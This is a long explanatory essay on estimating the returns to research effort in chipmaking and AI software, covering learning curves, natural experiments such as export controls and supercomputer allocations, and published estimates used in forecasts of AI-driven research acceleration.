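TSMC spent about $1.9 billion on research in 2014 and $6.4 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips, increased its research spending from about $1.4 billion to $4.7 billion. Their combined spending rose about 3.4-fold. If skilled wages kept rising 3.3 percent a year, as in Nintil's figures, the two companies' research effort grew about 2.4-fold, or 9 percent a year.

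Transistor density kept growing over much of the same period. Nvidia's GTX 980, a graphics chip from 2014, has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, and the H100 of 2022 has 98 million. That is growth of 25 percent a year, the same rate as between the two Intel chips from 1971 and 2014. Processors and graphics chips have different layouts, so the comparison could hide a modest slowdown. From the A100 to the H100, the rate was only 20 percent a year. Combining the 25 percent rate with the effort of TSMC and ASML gives an r of about 2.8, close to the 2.4 for TSMC and the equipment makers over the previous two decades.

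Adding chip designers changes the estimate considerably. Intel, which designs and manufactures chips, raised its research spending from $11.5 billion to $16.5 billion between 2014 and 2024, barely keeping pace with wages. Nvidia's grew from about $1.4 billion to $12.9 billion. Effort across all four companies grew about 6 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4. But much of Nvidia's research goes into software and chip layouts that make computing faster without making transistors smaller.

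None of these totals includes the factories needed to make denser chips, and factories cost much more than research. TSMC's capital spending rose from about $9.5 billion in 2014 to $30 billion in 2024, nearly five times its research budget that year. In 2020 the company planned to spend $12 billion on a factory in Arizona. By 2024 it was planning three there for more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Counting both capital spending and research as effort would barely change r, because they grew at similar rates, but it would greatly increase the estimated cost of each improvement.

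The estimate of r is least certain for price-performance. From the A100 to the H100, performance per dollar rose 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold, depending on the price, or 24 to 58 percent a year. If effort grew 6 to 9 percent a year, r could be from under 3 to nearly 10.

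## Whether spending causes progress or only accompanies it

Chip research budgets and transistor counts rose together for more than forty years, and the estimates of r rest on the assumption that the spending caused the growth in transistor counts. But both could have risen for other reasons. Chipmakers may have improved mainly through practice, as they made ever more chips. Advances in other fields, such as optics and materials, may have improved chips at a pace that chip companies' budgets didn't affect. Or the success of chips may have attracted the research money, as it did for AI chips after the release of ChatGPT.

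These accounts can all be partly true, but they imply different outcomes if a company halves its research budget. If research drives progress, the cut slows it. If practice at making chips drives progress, it slows only if the company also makes fewer chips. If advances elsewhere drive progress, or if the money merely follows success, the cut does little to slow it.

### Learning curves and time trends

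A learning curve is the regularity that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described it in 1936, and economists often call it Wright's law:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Z is the number of units made so far, c₀ is a constant, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b at 0.32, close to what Wright found for aircraft, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. If the 1,000th aircraft cost $100,000, the 2,000th would cost $80,000 and the 4,000th $64,000. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright studied only how a fixed design becomes cheaper to manufacture. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries, including some, like chipmaking, whose designs change constantly.

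The rival formula is a time trend, a generalised Moore's law in which cost falls at a constant rate m whatever anyone makes or spends:

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

In 1979 the economist Devendra Sahal showed that the two formulas can describe exactly the same data. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(gt). Then t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g, and putting this into the time trend gives

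cost = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is a learning curve with b equal to m/g, although experience had no effect on cost. If cost falls 10 percent a year and cumulative production grows 30 percent a year, both as continuous rates, b is one third and cost falls about 21 percent with each doubling. Estimates of r have the same weakness, because r is also one growth rate divided by another.

The formulas give different predictions only when production departs from its trend. If production growth in this example jumped from 30 to 60 percent a year, the learning curve would predict that cost falls 20 percent a year, while the time trend would still predict 10 percent.

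Reverse causation makes the problem worse, because falling prices also raise sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a model by the economist William Nordhaus that shows how far this can mislead. Cost falls at rate a with time and also falls with experience, with exponent b. Demand grows at rate d by itself, and each 1 percent fall in price adds a further ε percent. A researcher who compares cost with cumulative production and ignores time will then measure

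apparent b = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

Suppose practice has no effect, so the true b is zero. Suppose also that cost falls 10 percent a year for other reasons, demand grows 20 percent a year by itself, and ε equals 1. Production then grows 30 percent a year, and the apparent b is again one third. The data would fit a learning curve about as steep as Wright's, even though nobody learned anything from production. If a government bought extra units to bring the cost down, the purchases would cause no lasting fall in cost.

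### Forecasts for 62 technologies

If learning curves forecast costs much better than time trends do, that would be some evidence for learning. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data from before a chosen date, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible date.

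Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Sahal's argument explains why the margin was so small. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the Wright exponent b that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was very close to m/g, the rate at which its cost fell divided by the rate at which its cumulative production grew.

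One of the losing formulas made cost depend on the current year's production, as it would if large factories were simply cheaper to run. It did worse over short periods, which suggests that past production contains information that current production does not. Another formula combined learning with a time trend. It fitted past data well, but Nagy and colleagues dropped it because its forecasts were so erratic, a sign that such data cannot separate the effects of learning and time.

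Computing hardware, including transistors and memory chips, improved quickly but followed the same pattern as slower technologies such as beer brewing. Nagy and colleagues ranked the formulas on all the technologies together, so the ranking does not show which formula suits hardware best. They suspected that the time trend would become less accurate over long periods, because earlier work had found that information technology improved faster than exponentially.

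More forecasts did not show which formula was more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one formula forecast too high, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of learning from the effect of time, production must rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. American war production came close. Defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board revised its criteria for placing contracts, putting speed of delivery first and removing price.

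Orders also dropped when needs changed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and was making far fewer by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling even as output fell. This fits learning from cumulative production better than savings from a high rate of output, but a time trend could also explain it.

Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled many products whose output had risen and fallen at different times, and estimated

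monthly change in ln(cost) = −a − b × monthly change in ln(Z)

The constant a is the part of the fall that came with time, regardless of production. The data come from three sets of records, some of them from Ford's archives and a formerly classified munitions handbook.

| Records | Fall in cost per month | b | Fall per doubling of production | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
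| Hours of labour for 152 series, mostly aircraft | 6.6% | 0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 0.06 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 0.8% | 0.11 | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time thus each account for roughly half of the fall in cost. In an industry with an even split, doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would make costs fall one and a half times as fast, whereas a pure learning curve would predict that they fall twice as fast.

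The first row probably overstates learning. A factory that installs more machines needs fewer hours of labour per aircraft, even if the aircraft costs nearly as much as before. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the wartime cargo vessels, attributed most of the rise in shipyards' labour productivity to added equipment. The contract prices are the weakest evidence for learning, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch can have its own time trend. The margin of error on that result is wide, however. Lafond and colleagues had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, they assumed it equalled a fifth of each model's wartime output. Under other plausible guesses, the share due to time stayed below about 70 percent.

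The study is good evidence that a surge in orders lowers costs, but much weaker evidence about research spending, because Lafond and colleagues found no monthly research figures for individual products. Wartime research was also growing quickly, and if companies did more of it on the products they made most, its effects would look like learning. The share due to time does not show that progress happened without spending, because it includes any improvement that reached all the products at once, and some of those improvements must have come from research that others funded.

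The factories also mostly made fixed designs. Boeing had built only 134 of its 6,981 B-17 bombers when it settled on the basic design. A new generation of chips is a new design, so the wartime split between the effects of experience and time may not apply to chips.

### Sudden changes in computing power and funding

Laboratories with more computing power publish more AI papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power, measured in calculations per second, also tend to receive more citations. But successful laboratories can raise money for chips more easily, so the pattern would appear even if the chips contributed nothing to their research. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers gained computing power for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

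American universities got their first computers at different times, often depending on who would donate or pay for one. New York University got a UNIVAC I in November 1952, and the University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958. Until the late 1960s, researchers could rarely use a computer on another campus. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) studied 184 universities. It compared subjects that had relied on hand calculation in the early 1940s with subjects that had not, and then compared the gap between them at universities that had a computer with the gap at universities that did not yet have one.

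Ten years after a computer arrived at a university, the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences were publishing about 15 percent more than the others, and their papers received about 22 percent more citations. In the social sciences, the gains were 10 percent in publications and 32 percent in citations. Citation rates had been indistinguishable before the computers came, so it is unlikely that universities had bought computers for subjects already on the rise. This is strong evidence that computing power caused progress where calculation had held researchers back. But a first computer is a far bigger change than another thousand chips, so the result is weak evidence about the gain from expanding a modern data centre.

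Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied a change closer to that one. Scientists applied for time on a network of American supercomputers, and a committee judged how much each project needed. Demand always exceeded supply, so the network then cut every award by a formula based on how crowded it was that quarter. Two projects with equal needs could therefore get different amounts of computing. Across 711 projects, 10 percent more computing led to 15 percent more papers.

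That is an elasticity of 1.5, which cannot hold over a wide range, since ten times the computing would produce 32 times the papers. Some of the extra papers may have come from scientists moving time from other projects to the one with more computing. Citations fell, but journal quality did not change. Boudou and McKeon suggest that the scientists had taken up newer, less popular topics, which fewer people cite. The cause is clear in this case, but a count of papers is a loose measure of progress.

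Losing a research tool can be just as informative. When Google withdrew its services from mainland China, economists there published about 28 percent less than economists in neighbouring regions, according to *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024).

Losing a grant seems to matter less. Boudou and McKeon cite a study which found that grants from the US National Institutes of Health raised researchers' output only slightly, apparently because those who missed out found money elsewhere. The small effect therefore does not show that money is useless. Supercomputer time is harder to replace, which may be why its effect was so much larger.

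The best-known funding cuts in AI are poor evidence of whether spending causes progress. Britain sharply reduced its support for AI research after the Lighthill report of 1973 concluded that the field had fallen well short of its promises. Because slow progress caused the cut, the years of low funding that followed cannot show how much the lost money would have achieved.

### Chip export controls

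In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The controls seem at first to be a good natural experiment, because a foreign government restricted computing power for strategic reasons without changing Chinese researchers' skills.

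In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. The gap in computing is much larger, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Some of what American laboratories gain from their extra computing reaches Chinese models through published methods and distillation, so a lag of only months doesn't show that computing matters little. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

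The effect of the controls also cannot be inferred from the lag, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that neither the gap in computing power nor the gap in capability has changed much over time. If so, the controls have not yet changed relative computing power enough to test its effect on capability. Chinese companies have also smuggled in chips and rented others abroad, and Chan names a shortage of capital as another limit on their computing power.

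The controls may have changed research effort as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released models in late 2024 and early 2025 that performed nearly as well as leading American ones with much less training compute. Its leaders acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in computing, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replied that American companies constantly make their models more efficient too, so the controls weren't needed to explain DeepSeek's gains. Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have done without the controls, so its record does not settle the disagreement.

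An earlier set of controls provides a proper comparison group. In 2006 the US government planned to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had been importing the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the first group's research spending rose 49 percent and its patent applications rose 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications on related technology.

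The government had dropped goods partly because they mattered less to the military or were available elsewhere, so the two groups were not identical. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that controls cause companies to do more research. We cannot tell from patent counts whether those companies ended up with better technology than they would have had with American imports. For AI, the result implies that a ban can reduce computing power and increase research effort at the same time. A Chinese laboratory's progress after 2022 reflects both effects, and we cannot separate them using the controls alone.

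Evidence from chipmaking has a similar weakness. A process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and reportedly yields about a third as many working chips, according to the Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. But SMIC was already well behind TSMC before the 2022 export controls, so its current disadvantage does not measure their effect.

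### Anthropic's training delay

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he gave better security and alignment as the main reasons and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is useful for testing whether spending causes progress, because Anthropic did not act in response to slowing progress or a shortage of money.

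The effect of the delay has been forecast but not yet measured. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had run the delay through its model of AI development. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. This estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how research works, including that Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

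In the same model, a rule that makes companies wait before using each new AI system in their own research delays superintelligence far more than starting one training run late. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The rule would matter less if AI systems contribute less to research than the model assumes.

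The effect of the delay will be hard to measure. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than the gap between the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026. Two or three days would be about 0.1 points. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted, and a fall in its scores could come from that instead. Even a clear dip would mainly show the effect of training a model later, since the delay leaves most of the company's research effort in place.

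## Estimates of the returns to effort in software and AI research

Estimates of r for software come from past growth rates, as they do for chips, because nobody has yet run an experiment that shows how much faster AI software improves when research effort rises. The records for software are much poorer than those for chips. Most fields of software have no yearly measure of quality and no reliable count of the people who improved it. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4. Doubling research effort eventually makes software 1.7 times as efficient at the bottom of that range and 16 times as efficient at the top.

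### A chess program with a daily record

Developers propose changes to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and a testing network called Fishtest checks whether each change makes the program stronger. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of completed tests. A major contributor to Stockfish had recommended the test count as the measure of research effort.

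Chess ratings use Elo points, which reflect the results of games. Erdil and colleagues converted these points into computing power, using a known relationship between Stockfish's rating and its speed:

efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 143)

An improvement of 99 Elo points is therefore equivalent to doubling the computing power. On this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while the number of tests grew 23 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

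Erdil and colleagues then fitted the idea production function to the whole record by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They allowed for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, which is about a third of the r from simple division.

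The two values differ because division assumes steady growth. Let a be the yearly rate at which the growth rate g_A itself changes. The idea production function gives a = λ × g_R − β × g_A, and so

r = g_A / g_R + a / (β × g_R)

With the fitted values, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain only 19 percent growth in efficiency, so efficiency growth of 55 percent would be slowing by about 17 percent a year. Dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, and the second term subtracts 1.6 from that to account for the slowdown. Someone who used only the 2.4 would mistake a temporary burst of progress for a high return to effort.

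There is fairly good evidence that testing and progress are connected. If tests had no effect, including them in the model would improve its fit this much by chance only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and checked it against the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with tests as under one without them, which they considered only a slight advantage. The connection could also run the other way, since developers may test more ideas when the program is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not find anything that changed the number of tests for reasons unrelated to the program's progress.

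The standard error of r is 0.15, so the plausible range runs from a little over 0.5 to a little over 1.1. This range includes 1, above which progress would speed up if software supplied its own researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Stockfish more weight than any other field because its data are the best. But precise data on a chess program may be a poor guide to language models. Counting tests also leaves out the time developers spend thinking of changes. If that time grew more slowly than testing, the true r is higher.

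### Four fields with one growth rate each

For most software, researchers have only an average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields, and measured effort by the number of different authors in the OpenAlex database who had published papers on each. Two of the fields were computer vision, which is the recognition of images, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. The other two were satisfiability solvers, which work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes.

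Their Bayesian method starts with a wide range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it. Before seeing any data, they gave r a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. In the table, the growth rates of the number of authors follow from the doubling times and the values of r found by division.

| Field and period | Software efficiency doubles every | Growth of authors per year | r by division | Bayesian median r | 90% interval |
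|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Software for computer vision improved much faster than satisfiability solvers, yet its r is less than half as high because the number of authors publishing on it grew far faster. The high value for satisfiability solvers is also the least certain. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from a paper's abstract, which states that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law.

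All four medians are above 1, but three of the four intervals include values below 1. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because a single growth rate isn't enough to test whether the equation suits the field. Epoch AI adds that the estimates for these fields measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision estimate measures the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a program needs to learn a task. Neither measures the compute needed to run a finished program, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

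It is also hard to decide whose effort to count. For a chess program, effort could mean the few people working on the best engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a new field, counting only the narrow group usually gives a lower r, as counting Intel alone did for chips.

### When effort and progress rise together

More data does not always help. Erdil and colleagues also re-estimated r for the US economy, using the productivity and research figures that Bloom and colleagues had collected for 1948 to 2014. Their result of about 0.25 is close to the original estimate. But research effort and productivity had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, and this makes it very hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. A rough rule for the amount of useful information is

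effective observations = n × (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number of observations and ρ the correlation. For the US economy, 67 years of data shrink to the equivalent of about three. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. When they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress.

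The estimate of about 0.25 is reasonably precise for anyone who already believes that researchers drive productivity, but the data alone give little reason to believe it. Nor do they show that research is useless to the economy. The same problem arises in AI, because staff, computing power and software quality have all grown roughly exponentially, and the record is much shorter. It does not arise for Stockfish, because testing and efficiency followed visibly different paths.

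### Papers on language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and, for the first time in this series of estimates, language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in each field. Chan and colleagues give the central values of r as 1.2 to 1.9.

Language models had the highest central value and were the only field whose 90 percent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. If the central value for language models is correct, doubling the research effort on them would eventually make their training nearly four times as efficient.

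The number of papers is a weak measure of the effort behind these models, because leading companies often keep their work secret. The count for language models also leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which includes shortcuts between layers called residual connections. Ho and Whitfill trace this idea largely to computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

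### The argument that r exceeds 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most developed case for a high r. It defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. For example, r is about 1.7 if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, and about 0.6 if each takes three times as many. This definition agrees with the usual one when effort grows at a steady exponential rate, because the total then grows at the same rate.

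Much of Forethought's evidence is the five values from Erdil and colleagues, so it is not independent support. Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, as the field most like today's leading AI. That value depends heavily on the measured rate of progress. Forethought cites an OpenAI study in which the compute needed to train an image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a halving every 16 months rather than the 9 months used for the computer vision value. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, r would be about 0.8. That growth may have been different over the shorter period, but a different measured rate of progress can easily move the estimate across 1.

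Forethought's new evidence is about algorithms in general. In a survey of many kinds of algorithm, the median kind became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of American programmers grew about 12-fold and the number of new computer science graduates 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

This is weak evidence, and Forethought advises particular caution about it. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the number of programmers may have grown much faster or more slowly than the number of people who do. The median also depends heavily on which algorithms were surveyed. Close to half the kinds of algorithm in the survey had hardly improved, so a slightly different selection could have produced an r near zero.

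Forethought then argues that the field estimates are too low because they miss some kinds of progress. Better ways to refine and equip a trained model, and to make it run faster, multiply the gains from more efficient training. Forethought thinks including them could as much as double r, and that new abilities that don't show up as savings in compute could plausibly double it again. Its best guess for r is between about 1 and 4.

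Both adjustments are judgements. The first adds progress but doesn't account for how fast the research behind it grew. If that research grew faster than the research already counted, this would offset part of the increase. The second adjustment could even be in the wrong direction. Ho and Whitfill note that a more intelligent AI researcher may be worth far more than several ordinary ones, which would raise r. But if A measured intelligence directly, it might have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

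For comparison, Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson, one of its researchers, that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of total hardware research. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate is about five times. Even Forethought's high estimate for software is below both. Forethought expects r to fall as software nears its physical limits, though it sees no reason to think those limits are just above human ability.

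### An estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. They used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and weighted the two growth rates by each input's share of research spending. All the rates are continuous.

| Quantity | Growth rate per year | Equivalent yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
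| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3-fold |

They estimated that computing made up 59 to 75 percent of research spending and used the midpoint, 0.67, as its weight. This gives

growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Research effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency. The resulting r is half the central estimate of 1.9 based on the number of papers on language models. Both estimates use software growth of about threefold a year, so most of the gap comes from how they measure effort. An r of 1.9 implies that the number of papers grew only about half as fast as OpenAI's combined inputs, although the two records cover different years.

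Raising the weight from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers r only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.93. The estimate of software progress affects r much more, and published estimates vary widely.

| Yearly software progress | Continuous growth rate | r | Eventual gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.6 | 1.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.0 | 4-fold |
| 50-fold | 3.91 | 3.4 | 11-fold |

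The estimate of r exceeds 1 when software improves more than about 3.2-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of software progress is just below that rate, and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold is just above it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which would give an r of 0.8. Anson Ho later judged that progress across all stages of training was tenfold a year, which gives an r of 2.

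Recent data make even the 50-fold row hard to dismiss. METR's latest time horizons double every 3.6 months. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues fitted to earlier horizons, that pace would require software to improve roughly 40-fold a year, assuming training compute still grows a little over fourfold a year, which implies an r of about 3.2. But METR changed its tasks, and the relationship between compute and horizon may have changed too. AI systems also did some of the research in 2026, so measuring effort by staff and experimental compute probably understates its growth and so overstates r.

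The growth of effort is also uncertain, but within a smaller range. Ho and Whitfill estimated the growth of computing from OpenAI's yearly spending on it. If their figure of 1.3 measures growth in dollars spent, and the price of a calculation fell by a quarter each year, the quantity of computing grew by about 1.59 and r drops to 0.82. But they mention elsewhere that OpenAI had more than doubled its stock of computing in a year and that AI companies were almost doubling their staff. If both exactly doubled, effort would grow by 0.69 a year and r would be 1.6.

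### Weak points in the AI estimates

The calculation for OpenAI also divides one growth rate by another, so it assumes that software progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill consider this plausible but weakly supported, and point out that reasoning models may have sped progress up. If the growth rate of software efficiency was itself rising 20 percent a year, the formula used to correct the Stockfish estimate would raise r from 0.96 to 1.13 with a β of 1, or to 1.32 with the Stockfish β of 0.48. If the acceleration also means that software efficiency grew more than threefold a year on average, r would be higher still.

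The measure of OpenAI's inputs also leaves out the outside research it uses. Suppose half of its useful ideas came from universities, where effort grew only 0.3 a year. Total effort would then have grown by about 0.73 a year, and r would be 1.5. Ho and Whitfill think the adjustment probably goes in this direction, since staff and computing have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. But they note that outside ideas may be much less useful to a leading company, because universities can rarely test them in very large training runs.

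The separate estimates of λ and β are less believable than those of r. Across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast, despite any duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data.

The earlier survey had the same problem. Its median λ ranged from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for satisfiability solvers, and the 90 percent interval for computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.02. A single growth rate can narrow the range for the ratio of λ to β, but both numbers can still rise or fall together almost freely. The method also allowed only positive values of β, so its estimates for these fields aren't evidence that software gets harder to improve. The Stockfish estimate, which has a λ of only 0.39,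 does provide such evidence because its β is about seven standard errors above zero.

This matters for forecasts that depend on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues used the averages to project that software progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if AI systems did all AI research and nothing else held them back. With the same r but Stockfish's λ, the projected time is about four and a half years.

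How well r forecasts progress also depends on what future effort consists of. All the AI estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed that growth. Forethought lowers its range for r from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2 if computing power stays fixed. The size of the correction depends on how well researchers can make up for missing computing power, which the data do not settle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to the records of four leading laboratories and got different answers.

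## How far software progress depends on computing power and data

The estimates of r for AI treat research effort as a single quantity, but much of its recent growth came from computing power. If chips became scarce and only research labour kept growing, software might improve much more slowly than r suggests, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Larger training runs may also have raised measured software progress directly, by increasing the benefit of existing methods. Some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from better training data.

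### Researchers and experiments

How much extra researchers achieve with the same chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is near 0, a laboratory needs people and computing in fixed proportion, as a taxi company needs drivers and cars. If σ is above 1, one can largely replace the other. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

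R = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E is experimental compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. By the cost-share rule, the weight γ equals computing's initial share of research spending. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose γ is two thirds and a laboratory adds labour without adding any experimental compute.

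| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. The first tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results across the last three rows, so a laboratory could hire for years without learning which row applies to it.

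The difference becomes critical if AI systems take over all research labour. Better software would then supply more labour, while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu worked out when software progress would keep accelerating in this case. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple case without separate inputs. If σ equals 1, r × (1 − γ) has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, effort approaches its ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have made progress accelerate without AI.

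### The record of four laboratories

A company's purchases can reveal σ. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use more computing per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If a 1 percent rise in the relative wage goes with 2 percent more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing and labour looked like good substitutes.

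They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If training runs become a hundred times larger, each experiment needs a hundred times as much compute. This version therefore uses as its input the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which is its experimental compute divided by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

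The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, the price of a calculation fell greatly while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies bought so many more calculations that computing's share of spending rose, as happens when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. Frontier-sized experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies still spent a growing share on them, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

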